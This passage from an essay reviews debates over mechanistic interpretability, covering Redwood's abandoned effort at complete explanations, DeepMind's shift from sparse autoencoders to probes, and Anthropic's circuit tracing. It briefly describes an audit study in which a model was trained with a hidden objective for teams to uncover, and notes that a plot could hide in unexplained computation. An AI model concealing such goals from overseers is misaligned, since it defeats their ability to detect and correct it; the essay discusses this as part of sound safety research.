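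Sam Marks, another commenter, had trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model, both with its trained weights and with random ones. With random weights, most features followed no obvious pattern, and the clearest ones each responded to a single word. The features from the trained model seemed much easier to interpret, so they can't have come from the data alone. But a model could learn to group giraffes together and still represent them with the fifty variables, so the test doesn't rule out Bushnaq's example.

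In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind deprioritised sparse autoencoders after simple linear probes did better at recognising harmful requests. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) overstates this as a retreat from mechanistic interpretability in general. The team shifted effort from one favoured method to practical uses. In July, Nanda told Wiblin (2025) that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. He now expected a large chance of a moderate benefit, rather than a small chance of an enormous one.

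Anthropic remained more hopeful. In April 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more interpretability research and thought something like an MRI scan for AI was possible within five to ten years. Amodei (2025) also expected benefits outside safety, such as helping scientists understand the patterns that AI systems find in DNA and proteins.

Anthropic had just published circuit tracing, a method that replaces parts of a model with more interpretable features and maps how they lead to a particular answer. Among other things, it found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends in it. In 2023, Nanda had listed whether models plan among several speculative questions, and the Redwood side had said it would be shocked by success on even the easier ones. However, Anthropic reported that its maps gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts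 it tried, and even those maps left out part of the computation, so Greenblatt's complaint about partial mechanisms still applies.

Anthropic also tested interpretability in audits by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. Three succeeded, some with the help of sparse autoencoders. Greenblatt accepts that such work is useful but points out that the auditors mostly noticed which features were active, without explaining how the model computed anything. He thinks weaker, quickly built tools might have worked as well. Anthropic's 2026 work on verbalizable representations, the internal states a model can put into words, also concerns what a model represents more than how it computes those representations.

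Greenblatt mainly worries that Anthropic may rely on interpretability for more than it can deliver. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing the field, and prefers to judge its claims one by one. He has seen language generation go from a niche subject to the centre of AI, and reinforcement learning go from deeply unfashionable to highly sought after.

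### Complete explanations and useful ones

Redwood's results are mainly evidence about whether a network can be explained completely. Redwood was likely to fail even if this is possible, because the field was young and the team inexperienced. It had also divided its networks mostly into attention heads, which may be the wrong parts. But explaining how a small model chooses between two words should have been an easy case. If Greenblatt could not explain that choice after so much work, a complete account of a frontier model was probably much further away than Redwood had believed in 2021. Nanda changed his mind in a similar way in 2025, after his team had tried newer methods on larger models, so it is less likely that Redwood's mistakes were the only reason it failed.

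Continuing would have taken many people many years, and a partial success would have been of little use, since a plot could hide in the few per cent left unexplained. Redwood had no specific replacement ready in December 2022, but it had a list of safety problems with easier first steps, and that was enough to justify stopping. Redwood had not shown that complete explanation is impossible, and the argument about proteins, which would come closest to showing it, remains untested.

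Redwood had much less evidence against the usefulness of partial insight. The scrubbing scores are barely relevant to it, because an incomplete explanation can still reveal a hidden objective. The comparisons with simple baselines are relevant, but there were few of them, the models were weak, and Greenblatt thinks better execution would have helped. Continuing small projects would also have taken few resources. The best argument for stopping was that a probe or a direct question to the model often achieves the same thing with less effort. Google DeepMind's experience has supported that argument fairly well, but Anthropic's audits show that shallow looks inside a model can help.

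Shlegeris himself now says that interpretability research is still worth doing, for different reasons from the ones Redwood started with.
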